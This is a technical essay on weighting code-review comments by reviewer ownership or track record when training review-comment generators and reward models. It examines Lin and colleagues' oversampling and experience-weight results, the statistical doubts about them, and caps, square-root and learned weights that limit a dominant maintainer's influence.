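Turzo and Bosu studied OpenDev, the open-source community formerly called OpenStack, and got a different result. They labelled 2,500 review comments from its Nova project. Comments that were not useful scored 0, and each useful comment scored the average rating that surveyed developers had given to examples of its type, from 2.7 for layout to 4.5 for missing validation. They then used regression to relate the scores to 15 characteristics of the reviewer and the change.

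The reviewer's overall coding experience in the project was the strongest predictor, and more experience went with higher scores. Having reviewed the particular file before or written much of it had no detectable effect. Too little data doesn't fully explain this for past reviews, because the 95% confidence interval for a tenfold increase in them was narrow, from a loss of 0.05 points to a gain of 0.09.

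The disagreement is surprising because the two studies share an author, Amiangshu Bosu, and use similar rules for what counts as a useful comment. One likely reason is that the Microsoft study compared raw percentages. People who are new to a file are often new to the whole project, so their comments may be less useful. The OpenDev regression compares reviewers with similar coding experience, which removes much of this effect. The settings also differ, since Microsoft is a company and OpenDev is an open-source community with many casual contributors. OpenDev's developers also valued questions more than Microsoft's did. For a new dataset, it is safer to calculate ownership at several levels than to assume that the package is the right one.

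Even the OpenDev result is of little help in weighting a single comment, because the model's $R^2$, which measures fit from 0 to 1, is only 0.026. Turzo and Bosu think this is partly because most comments concern minor matters that anyone could raise. They also left the reviewer's total number of past reviews out of the model because it was so closely correlated with coding experience, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters.

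They also found that comments scored lower the more often the reviewer and author had reviewed together. The effect is small, but a maintainer who reviews nearly everything will build up a long history with every regular author.

### Very experienced and inexperienced reviewers compared

Lin and colleagues compared comments from reviewers at the two extremes of ownership. Experienced reviewers were at least two standard deviations above the mean on all six ownership measures, two at each of the three levels. At the repository level, this meant reviewing at least 63% of the pull requests and making at least 34% of the commits. Inexperienced reviewers had zero on all six measures. The training set included 232 comments from experienced reviewers and 1,031 from inexperienced ones. Two of the researchers read 88 comments from each group, without information about the reviewers, and labelled them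 together.

The experienced reviewers made more suggestions and explained themselves more often, by 34 percentage points. They wrote more about functional defects, missing validation, logic errors and misused interfaces, while the inexperienced reviewers wrote more about names and layout. Most of the functional problems that inexperienced reviewers found were obvious syntax errors. One experienced reviewer asked for two calls to be moved because their order violated the HTTP/2 specification.

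This evidence favors dominant maintainers, since anyone who has reviewed 63% of a repository's pull requests is one, but it compares them with people who had no history in the project. In the invented payments project, the choice is mostly between A and other regular reviewers such as B, C and D. The Microsoft figures suggest that regulars differ little, because comments stopped getting more useful after a reviewer had reviewed a file about five times. So there is reasonable support for giving a newcomer's comments less weight than a regular's, but much less support for giving A's more weight than B's.

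The comparison has two other limits. Lin and colleagues sampled comments rather than people, so a few maintainers who explain themselves well could have written many of the 232. The labels also describe only each comment's topic and how informative it was, not whether it was correct.

Bugs found later are a better test of correctness. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, judged reviews at Mozilla by the defects they missed. According to Turzo and Bosu's summary, changes had fewer such defects when the reviewer had more experience with the project. Lin and colleagues cite a similar study by Thongtanunam and colleagues, in which modules were more likely to have defects if their reviewers lacked both authoring and reviewing experience. These results concern whole reviews or modules, so they can't show which of a maintainer's comments helped prevent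 defects.

### Track records

A more direct approach is to use a reviewer's *track record*, the fraction of their earlier comments that led to a change in the code. It has to come from the full, unfiltered review log, because a dataset of triplets contains only comments that a revision followed, so every reviewer in it would have a perfect record. As with ownership, only comments whose outcome was known before time $t$ should count.

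Small numbers are a problem here. A newcomer whose only three comments all led to changes has a rate of 100%, which no regular reviewer will match. *Partial pooling* deals with this by estimating each reviewer separately while pulling estimates based on little data towards the group average. If $k_i$ of reviewer $i$'s $n_i$ comments led to changes and the group average is $\bar p$, the pooled rate is

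$$\hat p_i = \frac{k_i + m\,\bar p}{n_i + m}$$

This is the rate the reviewer would have after $m$ extra comments that succeeded at the group's average rate. The table again uses invented figures, with a group average of 65% and $m = 20$. K and L are new to the payments project.

| Reviewer | Comments that led to a change | Raw rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,355 of 5,000 | 67.1% | 67.1% |
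| F | 180 of 240 | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| K | 3 of 3 | 100% | 69.6% |
| L | 0 of 2 | 0% | 59.1% |

K and L end up near the average, as they should after so few comments, while A's rate hardly moves.

The right value of $m$ depends on how much reviewers differ. If their underlying rates have variance $v$, then $m = \bar p(1-\bar p)/v - 1$. A value of 20 fits a group whose rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and $m$ should be larger if reviewers are more alike. The average $\bar p$ should count each reviewer equally, perhaps leaving out people with very few comments. An average over all comments would mostly reflect A's rate and pull the newcomers' estimates towards it.

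The same formula helps with ownership in small packages. If a folder has had one pull request and the reviewer commented on it, package ownership is 1.0. If that reviewer's repository ownership is 0.03, using it in place of $\bar p$ with $m = 10$ lowers package ownership to 0.12. For a reviewer with the same repository ownership who had reviewed 37 of a folder's 100 pull requests, package ownership would only drop from 0.37 to 0.34.

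A reviewer's track record also depends heavily on how we decide whether a comment led to a change. Bosu and colleagues tried several distances between the comment and the later edit, up to ten lines, and got the best results with one line. Of the comments followed by an edit that close, 88% were useful. But the one-line rule missed 22% of the useful comments, and an edit near a comment is sometimes unrelated to it.

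Others rely on the "resolved" mark on a discussion thread. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted an AI reviewer's comment on GitHub as useful if a person had marked its thread as resolved or had said that the problem was fixed. Of 53,086 comments, 37,512 (71%) met this definition. They cite another study in which 60% to 70% of comments by language models stayed unresolved. The studies' data also differ, but with gaps this large, rates are comparable only within one project and under one definition.

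A comment that leads to no change isn't necessarily wrong. *Demystifying Code Snippets in Code Reviews* (2023) examined reviewers' suggestions in the OpenStack and Qt communities. Code authors rejected suggestions mainly because they were flawed or because the author had a different opinion. A review log seldom records which reason applied. In the data of Cynthia and colleagues, only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments had received any reply.

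### How activity and authority distort the scores

Review ownership measures activity. A reviewer gets credit for a pull request after leaving a single comment, however trivial, so whoever takes part in the most reviews gets the highest score. Weighting comments by review ownership therefore partly counts activity twice. In the invented project, A wrote 3.3 times as many comments as B. If review ownership followed the same proportions and the weights were proportional to it, A would have about 11 times (3.3 × 3.3) as much influence as B, without any evidence that A's comments were better.

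Ownership also depends on how much everyone else does. A person who has reviewed 100 pull requests has an ownership of 0.83 in a project with 120 and 0.02 in a project with 5,000, though the amount of practice is the same. A reviewer may have high ownership only because nobody else was available. At OpenDev, the experience measure that predicted useful comments was an absolute count: the number of files the reviewer had submitted as an author, on a logarithmic scale. Such a count is easier to compare across repositories, and a reviewer can't raise it by commenting more. Commenting more doesn't raise authoring ownership either, but authoring ownership is harder to compare across repositories than a count.

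Using a reviewer's track record avoids rewarding volume, but it can't distinguish code authors who agree with the reviewer from those who comply because the reviewer can block the merge. Bosu and colleagues found that comments were useful 88% of the time when the code author didn't reply in the thread, against 49% when the author did. After reading examples, they interpreted the silence as implicit agreement. Code authors could equally have stayed silent because they saw no point in arguing with a maintainer.

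A's 300 requests to delete `return None` show how this can inflate a maintainer's score. Suppose the authors complied every time. If 65% of A's other 4,700 comments led to changes, A's total is 3,055 + 300 = 3,355, the figure in the table. A's personal taste has raised the track record from 65% to 67.1%. Partial pooling doesn't correct this, because it only guards against small samples and A has 5,000 comments.

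A track record also doesn't capture the differences that Lin and colleagues found. All the comments they compared had triggered changes, so the remarks about layout had succeeded as often as the warnings about defects.

There is little direct evidence about authority. *Investigating technical and non-technical factors influencing modern code review* (Baysal, Kononenko and colleagues, 2016) found that the organization involved and the developers' profiles can significantly affect the outcome of a review. The analysis considered the patch writer's experience and the reviewer's workload and activity, but did not isolate the effect of the reviewer's power to refuse a change. In the Mozilla survey, 54 people named further influences on whether a patch is accepted. Seven of them mentioned the reviewer's expertise, personality or style, and five mentioned relationships or trust. So some developers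 think it matters who the reviewer is, though the survey doesn't measure how much.

A project can look for the effect in its own log by checking whether a reviewer's track record rises suddenly when they gain the right to merge, or when they are added to CODEOWNERS where an owner's approval is compulsory. Knowledge grows gradually, so a sudden rise would point to authority. The rate from before the promotion is then the better estimate, if there are enough comments to calculate it. For reviewers who have always been maintainers, comments on other maintainers' code are a fairer sample, because those authors are freer to refuse. Counting an explicit "good catch" separately from silent compliance also helps, as does asking several colleagues whether they would have requested the same change.

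## Weighting comments by reviewer experience during training

A developer can use ownership scores in training either by showing the model experienced reviewers' comments more often or by multiplying the loss on those comments by a larger weight. Lin and colleagues have tried both, and their experiments are the main evidence on whether reviewer experience is a useful training signal.

### Repeating experienced reviewers' comments

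In *Improving Automated Code Reviews*, Lin, Treude and Thongtanunam (2024) began by repeating some comments in the training data, which is usually called *oversampling*. They used the traditional 5% ownership threshold to identify each repository's major authors and major reviewers. They then trained three models, each with four copies of every comment from a different group (a 400% oversampling rate).

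| Comments repeated | Share of training data before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| People who were both major authors and major reviewers | 14% | 39% |
| All major authors | 21% | 52% |
| All major reviewers | 35% | 68% |

The first results looked promising, but the two raters often disagreed. Of 100 comments by the unweighted model, 15 made the same point as the human reviewer, compared with 16 to 21 for the models trained with oversampling. The number of comments that gave an explanation rose from 4 to between 9 and 16. On an initial 25 comments, the raters' Cohen's kappa for whether a comment applied to the code at all was only 0.12 to 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

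Lin and colleagues published a longer study in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in 2025, for which they rebuilt the oversampled models with newly collected project histories and set the labelling rules more carefully. The earlier gain in comments matching the human's point reversed, with 20 matches for the unweighted model and 14 to 19 for the oversampled models. The oversampled models still gave more explanations, with 16 to 20 against the unweighted model's 8.

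The unweighted model had a BLEU score of 7.27 in both papers. (BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a generated comment shares with the human one.) But its count of matches went from 15 to 20. Changing the sample or the labelling rules can apparently move these counts by as much as many of the disputed improvements.

Lin and colleagues replaced oversampling because the 5% threshold is arbitrary and may not suit every project, and because finding a good oversampling rate means training a new model for each candidate rate. The threshold is also crude, since it gives a reviewer with 6% ownership the same four copies as one with 60%.

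Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that repeating examples is equivalent to weighting them if every training step uses the whole dataset. The methods differ in real training, which uses small random batches. In experiments on machine translation, repeating the scarce language's sentences made the training steps less erratic than weighting them, so the model learned faster, but it also overfitted the scarce language more easily. Overfitting is a reasonable worry for Lin and colleagues' oversampled models, which saw each repeated comment 120 times over 30 passes through the data. To limit overfitting, Li and colleagues oversampled heavily at the start of training and then returned to the natural proportions.

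### Ownership as a loss weight

The replacement is an *experience weight*, a multiplier on a comment's training loss that rises with its reviewer's ownership. Write $c$ for the code change, $y_1, \dots, y_k$ for the words of the reviewer's comment, and $x$ for the reviewer's ownership when they posted it. The loss for that comment is

$$L = e^{1+x}\sum_{t=1}^{k} -\log P(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

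Lin and colleagues tried four choices of $x$: authoring ownership, review ownership, the average of the two, and the larger of the two. They calculated each for the repository, the subsystem and the package, which gives twelve models.

The table shows how much the choice can affect the weight of the comment about the possible crash in the C# code. Each weight is relative to that of a comment from a reviewer with no history.

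| Choice of $x$ | Repository: ownership | Repository: relative weight | Package: ownership | Package: relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoring | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| Review | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.37 | 1.45 |
| Average | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| Larger | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.37 | 1.45 |

The weights run from 2.72 when $x$ is 0 to 7.39 when $x$ is 1. The 1 in the exponent multiplies every comment's loss by 2.72, which should have almost no effect because the AdamW optimizer used here scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. The weights therefore affect training mainly through their ratios, and no comment can weigh more than 2.72 times another.

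Most ratios are far smaller. Review ownership in a repository averages 0.21 over the training comments, and a comment at that average weighs 1.23 times as much as a newcomer's. For authoring ownership in the package, which produced some of the best results, the average is 0.12 and the ratio is 1.13. Lin and colleagues chose the exponential to separate reviewers more strongly. It separates them more than a weight of $1+x$ would, but far less than a weight of $x$. In the C# example, a comment at review ownership of 0.37 weighs 1.4 times as much as one at 0.03 under the exponential, and would weigh 12 times as much under a weight of $x$.

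In PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks, the loss takes three lines:

```python
def experience_weighted_loss(word_losses, is_word, ownership):
    # one row per comment, one column per word; is_word is 0 for padding
    per_comment = (word_losses * is_word).sum(dim=1)
    return (torch.exp(1 + ownership) * per_comment).mean()
```

Experienced reviewers explain themselves more often, so their comments may be longer, and summing over words gives longer comments more influence. Dividing `per_comment` by `is_word.sum(dim=1)` gives the average per word instead.

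All the models started from CodeReviewer, a 225-million-parameter language model from 2022 that shares its name with the dataset. The cleaned training set contained 141,259 comments from 10,583 reviewer accounts. Lin and colleagues had removed the bots and 7,322 comments that consisted only of replacement code. When those comments were left in, the model learned to copy the submitted code, which raised its BLEU score but ruined its ability to write ordinary comments. Anyone who trains on GitHub reviews should probably filter them the same way.

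### Results for the twelve models

Two doctoral students who had worked as software engineers labelled the comments that each model generated for the same 100 code changes. They didn't know which model had generated which comment. A comment was *applicable* if it made a valid point about the change, even if the human reviewer hadn't made that point.

| Measure (counts are out of 100) | Human | Unweighted | Average of the twelve | Range | Best model |
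|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | – | 7.27 | 7.48 | 7.29–7.60 | Authoring or average, repository |
| Same point as the human | – | 20 | 20.8 | 17–23 | Review, repository or subsystem |
| Applicable | 100 | 42 | 47.8 | 37–54 | Authoring, subsystem |
| Suggests a solution | 87 | 27 | 31.6 | 24–42 | Authoring, package |
| Explains itself | 68 | 8 | 12.5 | 10–18 | Review, subsystem |
| Confused question | 3 | 7 | 3.4 | 2–6 | Three models tied at 2 |
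| About a functional issue | 35 | 7 | 11.0 | 8–16 | Average, package |

The paper's summary reports the best increases: 29% in applicable comments, 56% in suggestions and 129% in functional issues. No single model achieved all three. The model with the most comments about functional issues, 16, had only 46 applicable comments and 31 suggestions. Weighting by authoring ownership in the package came closest to doing well on all three measures, with 53 applicable comments, 42 suggestions and 13 functional issues. On average, the twelve models gained about six applicable comments, five suggestions and four functional issues per 100. These averages are a fairer estimate of what a new user could expect than the best result on each measure.

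Weighting hardly changed how often the model matched the human comment. Lin and colleagues hadn't expected it to, because the test comments came from reviewers of every level, while the weights were meant to make the model comment more like experienced ones. The 2024 paper provides a little evidence on whether they did, with a separate count of matches for 32 test comments by people who were both major authors and major reviewers. The unweighted model matched 6 of them, as did the model that saw such people's comments four times as often. The model trained with all major authors' comments repeated matched 11.

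The BLEU scores cover all 12,369 test comments, so sampling error affects them less. All twelve weighted models beat the unweighted one, but by no more than 0.33 points. In the examples with the largest gains, Lin and colleagues found that the weighted models more often included a code snippet in the comment, which can produce a near-exact match. Such snippets can help a code author, but a higher BLEU score doesn't imply a better reviewer. One of the two models tied for the highest BLEU score also had the fewest applicable comments, 37. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026), which covers 104 papers, lists reliance on misaligned or uncalibrated metrics among the field's main gaps.

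The weighted models also commented on different subjects. The unweighted model made no applicable comments about documentation, while each weighted model made between one and six. Comments about formatting fell from six to between three and five.

### How much of this could be chance

A count from a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten either way. Lin and colleagues compared each weighted model with the unweighted one using a one-tailed test, which checks only for improvement, so a smaller difference counts as significant than in a two-tailed test. For applicable comments, suggestions and functional issues, one model out of twelve was significantly better at the 5% level, and it was a different model for each measure.

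The rise from 42 to 54 applicable comments has a one-tailed p-value of 0.045 and would miss the 5% level in a two-tailed test. The p-values for the best results on suggestions and functional issues are 0.013 and 0.023. If weighting had no effect and the twelve comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one reaching the 5% level. The comparisons share a baseline, so the true chance is probably lower. The Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for multiple comparisons, would require a p-value below 0.0042, and all three are well above that.

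Across all quality labels and subject categories, there are about 300 comparisons between a weighted model and the unweighted one. Of these, 27 were significant, and chance alone would produce about 15. Nine of the 27 were rises from zero to three or four comments. Those counts are too small for the test to be reliable, and the rises would not be significant under Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better.

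The choice of test put the method at a disadvantage. Every model commented on the same 100 changes, so a paired test, which compares two models change by change, would probably detect smaller differences. Lin and colleagues have released their research outputs, so other researchers could run a paired test.

A more serious problem is that they trained only one model for each setting, and the counts for authoring ownership suggest that this matters. Ownership in the repository and ownership in the subsystem have a correlation of 0.85 across the training comments, so the two sets of weights are similar. Yet of the twelve models, the repository model had the fewest applicable comments, 37, and the subsystem model had the most, 54. Such a small change in the weights is unlikely to have caused this gap by itself. More likely, training the same model twice would give noticeably different counts.

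Research on image classifiers supports that suspicion. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. For each weight, they trained networks from nine random starting points and took the majority vote. On average, 82% of the weights gave the same answer on a test image, compared with 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their starting point.

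The same doubt applies to Lin and colleagues' argument for combining ownership levels. They found that 32% to 44% of the applicable comments from each authoring model were unique to its level, and concluded that the levels capture different perspectives. But two training runs with the same comment weights might differ as much.

Three inexpensive controls would settle most of this:

- Train the unweighted model several times with different random seeds, to see how far the counts vary.
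- Shuffle the ownership values among the comments and train again. This keeps the same set of weights, including the common factor of 2.72, but breaks their link with experience.
- Give the larger weights to inexperienced reviewers. In the 2024 paper, Lin and colleagues planned a comparison of this kind with oversampling, but none of the sixteen models in the later study provides it.

The main evidence for a real effect is that all twelve weighted models and all three oversampled models produced more explanations and fewer confused questions than the unweighted model. Oversampling changes the balance of the data more than weighting does, and the oversampled models produced more explanations (16 to 20, against 10 to 18 for the weighted models). We would expect this if experienced reviewers' habits were the cause, since they explain themselves more. However, all fifteen models were compared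 with the same unweighted model, so they would all look good if its training run had been unlucky. The oversampled models also improved little on functional issues and suggestions, which makes the best weighted results there harder to attribute to experience.

### Weights that wear off

Even a large weight may have little lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton found that weighting changed their classifiers' decisions early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most weighted models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The same thing happened when they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. Once a network can classify every training example correctly, improving on one example no longer means getting another wrong, so the weights make little difference. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which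 switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the pattern theoretically.

This is a bigger concern for a reward model than for a model that writes comments. Many different comments could suit the same diff, so a model that writes them has difficulty fitting them all, at least until it starts to memorize them. A large reward model only has to rank two versions correctly, and with enough passes it may do so for nearly every training pair. Training for few passes should preserve more of the effect of the comment weights. The reviewer share is then a better guide to who influenced the model than it would be after long training.

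### What the formula does to reviewer A's share

How far weighting by review ownership counts activity twice depends on the formula. Suppose that in the invented payments project each reviewer's review ownership equals their share $s_i$ of the comments. Reviewer $i$'s share of the training weight is then

$$\frac{s_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j s_j\,e^{s_j}}$$

For A, the numerator is $0.5 \times e^{0.5} = 0.824$ and the sum over all ten reviewers is 1.371, so A's share rises from 50% to 60%. The table compares this with oversampling every reviewer at or above 5%, and with weights directly proportional to ownership.

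| Reviewer | All weights 1 | Weight $e^{1+x}$ | Four copies from 5% up | Weight $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60.1% | 54.9% | 85.0% |
| B | 15% | 12.7% | 16.5% | 7.6% |
| C | 10% | 8.1% | 11.0% | 3.4% |
| D | 8% | 6.3% | 8.8% | 2.2% |
| E | 5% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| F to J, each | 2.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Effective number of reviewers | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The exponential weighting reduces the influence of all nine of A's colleagues, though much less than proportional weights do. Oversampling doesn't reduce the shares of B to E, but it cuts the combined share of F to J from 12% to about 3%.

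A's real share could be somewhat above 60%, because review ownership can exceed comment share, or below it, because A wrote the earliest comments with little history. A's share could be at most 73%, if A had an ownership of 1 throughout and everyone else had 0.

Authoring ownership doesn't compound comment volume as directly. If the ten reviewers had each written a tenth of the commits, their weights would be equal and A's share would stay at 50%. But people who write much of the code tend to do much of the reviewing too, so some compounding would remain. In the study, package-level authoring ownership did about as well as review ownership, so it is the safer choice for a project with a dominant reviewer. A project that weights comments by experience also needs to limit each reviewer's total influence, whichever measure it uses.

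Pooling several repositories creates a further distortion, because a reviewer with 100 reviews has an ownership of 0.83 in a small project and 0.02 in a large one. Under the exponential formula, a comment from the small project would then weigh 2.25 times as much as one from the large project.

### From comment writers to reward models

Lin and colleagues did not test whether one reviewer's habits came to dominate a model, and their data would have made this hard to detect. The training set averages 272 comments per repository, so one person is unlikely to have written a large share of it. The test comments came from 300 other repositories, where a preference specific to one training project would seldom be relevant. A company that trains on its own repository has neither safeguard. Lin and colleagues advise adding comments from similar mature projects, because a single project seldom has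 enough from experienced reviewers. The added comments would also dilute the influence of someone like A.

Their quality measures can't separate expertise from taste either. Suppose a model has learned from A to write, "You can delete `return None`, since Python returns it anyway." A rater would probably mark that comment as applicable, as a suggestion and as explained, so learning A's taste would improve the model's score on all three measures. Experience weighting would make the model more likely to learn that taste. In the invented project, A's 300 requests of this kind would rise from 3% to 3.6% of the training weight, while all of F's comments together would fall from 2.4% to 1.8%.

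The study trained models to write comments, so its results may not carry over to reward models. The same weights can easily be used in the Bradley-Terry loss, as the $w_i$ on each pair. But the best-supported gains are in how comments are written, specifically whether they give reasons or sound confused. A reward model that scores code doesn't take the comment as input, so it can't benefit from better wording. It could benefit if experienced reviewers' pairs contain more fixes for real faults. The evidence for this is that experienced reviewers raised more functional defects in the comparison of actual human comments. A model that scores review comments does take the wording as input, so it might learn to score explanations more highly, or just the dominant maintainer's phrasing.

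Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. CodeReviewer is far smaller than current models, and even its best weighted version wrote 46 inapplicable comments out of 100. Current models generally offer solutions and reasons without special training, so weighting would probably improve the wording of their comments less. Experience weights might still help a model learn about a particular project, since that knowledge is harder to get elsewhere.

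Later work has mostly used other approaches. *SecureReviewer* (2025) also reweights the loss when training language models to review code, but it gives extra weight to security-critical words, regardless of who wrote them. This improved both the detection of security issues and the comments about them, which suggests that a weighted loss can still be useful with newer models. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) uses a language model to curate the review comments themselves.

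Weights also can't supply information that is missing from the input. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that comments that depend on something outside the diff teach a model to guess. If experienced reviewers write more of these comments, such as A's remark about double charging, weighting their comments more heavily also gives more weight to the ones that teach guessing. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the limited context limits what their method can achieve.

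## Limiting the total influence of one reviewer

In the invented project, the experience-weight formula raised A's share of the training weight from 50% to 60%. To lower that share, the project has to limit the total weight on A's comments, either with a rule based on how many comments each person wrote or by learning the weights from data.

### One disagreement between A and everyone else

Suppose A wants every function to have a single `return` at the end, while the other nine reviewers want functions to return as early as possible. The question comes up in 5% of each reviewer's comments, so A has asked for a single return 250 times, and the others have asked for early returns 250 times between them.

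Let $d$ be the score a reward model gives A's style minus the score it gives the other style. Let $W_A$ be the total weight on A's 250 preference pairs and $W_O$ the total on the others' 250. The Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs is

$$L(d) = -\frac{W_A \log \sigma(d) + W_O \log \sigma(-d)}{W_A + W_O}$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = W_A/(W_A+W_O)$, which gives a gap of $d = \ln(W_A/W_O)$. With every weight at 1, the gap is $\ln(250/250) = 0$, and the model scores both styles equally. With experience weights, $W_A$ is $250 \times e^{0.5} = 412$ and $W_O$, the total for the other nine reviewers, is 273. Both figures leave out the factor of 2.72 that all comments share. The gap is now $\ln(412/273) = +0.41$, so the model gives the higher score to a style that nine out of ten reviewers reject.

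The gap reflects how many weighted votes each style gets, not how much anyone cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that standard preference learning combines the preferences of people who disagree by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), even with unlimited samples, a single Bradley-Terry score converges to the Borda result rather than to people's average utility. The weights therefore determine how many votes each reviewer gets.

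### A cap on each reviewer's comments

A *hard cap* counts at most $K$ comments from each person. A cap of 1,500 reduces A's count from 5,000 to 1,500, leaves B at the limit, and affects nobody else. A random 1,500 of A's comments should include 75 about return statements, so the gap is $\ln(75/250) = -1.20$. The cap treats comments below the limit as equally useful whoever wrote them, and comments above it as adding nothing.

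Deleting the excess would remove 3,500 comments, or 35% of the project's data, probably including some of A's warnings about double charging. Keeping all 5,000 of A's comments at a weight of 0.3 each produces the same gap.

A limit on a person's share takes slightly more work, because lowering A's total raises everyone else's share. To hold every reviewer to a share $s$, with $c$ people at the limit and $R$ comments from the rest, set

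$$K = \frac{sR}{1 - cs}$$

For a limit of 20%, both A and B reach the cap, so $K = 0.2 \times 3{,}500 / 0.6 = 1{,}167$. No cap can bring every share below 10% in a project with ten reviewers.

There is a theoretical reason to think that the extra comments are worth less. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a bound on how far the training loss can be from the loss over a whole population. With $m$ people who each label $n$ examples, its main term is proportional to

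$$\sqrt{\frac{W/n + B}{m}}$$

$W$ is the average variance of the loss within one person's examples, and $B$ is the variance between people's average losses. More examples per person reduce only the part that comes from $W$. If $W$ is 100 times $B$, raising $n$ from 1,500 to 5,000 lowers the term by about 2%, while doubling the number of people lowers it by 29%. The bound assumes that the people are a random sample of the population, which a project's maintainers aren't. It also assumes that one person's examples are draws from a fixed distribution, so it may undervalue a comment about a part of the code that A has never reviewed.

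An experiment on emails found similar diminishing returns. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) trained the small language model GPT-2 on about 240,000 Enron emails. The median sender had written 2 of them and the busiest 5,049. In the runs without privacy noise, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text) was 23.00 with two emails per sender, 19.88 with five and 19.53 with ten. Drawing a fresh sample from each sender at every training step lowered it to 18.64, which favors down-weighting over permanent deletion. However, the two methods also cut the text differently, which may account for some of the difference.

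Developers of code models already limit dominant sources, but by repository rather than by reviewer. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes training data that includes pull requests with their review comments. Its sampling rule kept a repository's only pull request with probability 0.8, lowered the probability linearly to 0.1 at 1,000 pull requests, and kept about 100 from any larger repository. Zhu and colleagues used the same rule for a baseline dataset, which left 2.1 million pull requests.

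I would not copy this rule for reviewers, because it can give people less total weight for having written more, which a cap should never do. Under the rule, a repository with 571 pull requests keeps about 229 of them, while one with 1,000 keeps only 100. In the invented project, it would leave E with about 225 comments and A with 100.

### Power weights and equal weights

*Power weights* avoid a sharp limit. A reviewer with $n$ comments gets a total weight of $n^\alpha$, so each comment has weight $n^{\alpha-1}$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives raw counts, and $\alpha = 0$ gives every reviewer equal weight.

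Square-root weights, with $\alpha = 0.5$, are a common compromise. A's total is $\sqrt{5000} = 70.7$ and the other nine square roots add up to 198.5, so the gap is $\ln(70.7/198.5) = -1.03$. Using these weights assumes that people who comment more have more to teach, with diminishing returns. No comments are discarded, but each of A's comments counts for less than a quarter as much as one of F's.

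Equal weight per reviewer gives A one vote against nine, a gap of $\ln(1/9) = -2.20$. It assumes that all ten people are equally good judges and discards any evidence of experience in their comment counts, since one of F's comments now counts as much as 21 of A's.

| Weighting | Weight for A's style | Weight for the other style | A's share | Score gap | Effective number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
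| Experience | 412 | 273 | 60.1% | +0.41 | 2.6 |
| Raw counts | 250 | 250 | 50.0% | 0 | 3.4 |
| Square root | 3.54 | 9.92 | 26.3% | −1.03 | 7.2 |
| Cap of 1,500 | 75 | 250 | 23.1% | −1.20 | 6.3 |
| Equal per reviewer | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10.0% | −2.20 | 10 |

Equal weighting looks best in the table because the nine happen to agree. It does much worse when many people comment only once. If 90 people add one comment each, they get 90% of the training weight under equal weighting, 25% under square-root weights, and 1.4% under the cap. A minimum number of comments per reviewer would help, but the cap is a safer starting point for a public project.

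The best-known comparison of these rules is in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 language model. It applied the rules to tasks rather than reviewers, training one model on many language tasks at once. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, equal mixing scored 76.1, the caps scored between 79.8 and 81.7, and square-root weights scored 81.9. Square-root weights were the best power weights in most cases. The best cap varied by task, but for most tasks it was neither the smallest nor the largest. The paper suggests that equal mixing may have done badly partly because the model overfitted the small tasks.

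Reviewers with few comments could cause the same problem. If training draws 10,000 examples and is equally likely to pick each reviewer, it uses each of F's comments about four times and only a fifth of A's. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes that sampling in proportion to size minimizes this kind of repetition. But the T5 tests rewarded a model for doing well on every task, including the largest, so a project that wants to learn less from its largest source can't use these scores to choose a rule.

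None of the rules stops the model from learning a preference that no other reviewer contradicts. Only A objects to `return None`, so every preference pair about it comes from A. With $W_O = 0$, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever positive weight A's comments have. A cap cuts those 300 requests from 3% to 1.4% of the training weight, which should slow the learning. Early stopping or a penalty on large scores would then leave a smaller gap, but the model would still have no data on what A's colleagues prefer.

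### Learning the weights from a trusted set

A developer can use *learned weights* instead of a fixed rule. The developer chooses a small *target set* of trusted judgements, trains the model, and works out how changing each training weight would affect the loss on that set. The developer then adjusts the training weights and repeats. This assumes that the target set represents what the model should learn, and the method can discard any source that doesn't help with that set.

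The most direct evidence for reward models comes from *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026). They trained Bradley-Terry models on 155,577 human preferences between chatbot answers. Their target set had 6,796 pairs from mathematics, science and coding, labelled by qualified people or by checks against known answers. On a separate test set of the same size, learned weights reduced the loss from the unweighted model's 0.6631 to 0.5572. Scoring both answers equally would give a loss of 0.69, so the unweighted model had learned very little about this kind of question.

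The weighted model had an advantage because it used the target pairs and the unweighted one didn't, so Driss and colleagues also compared ways of using a fixed number of these pairs. At every number they tried, reserving 250 as the target and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them. In another test, they added examples that the data's publisher had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The learned weights on those examples fell, and in almost all cases the model recovered the lost performance.

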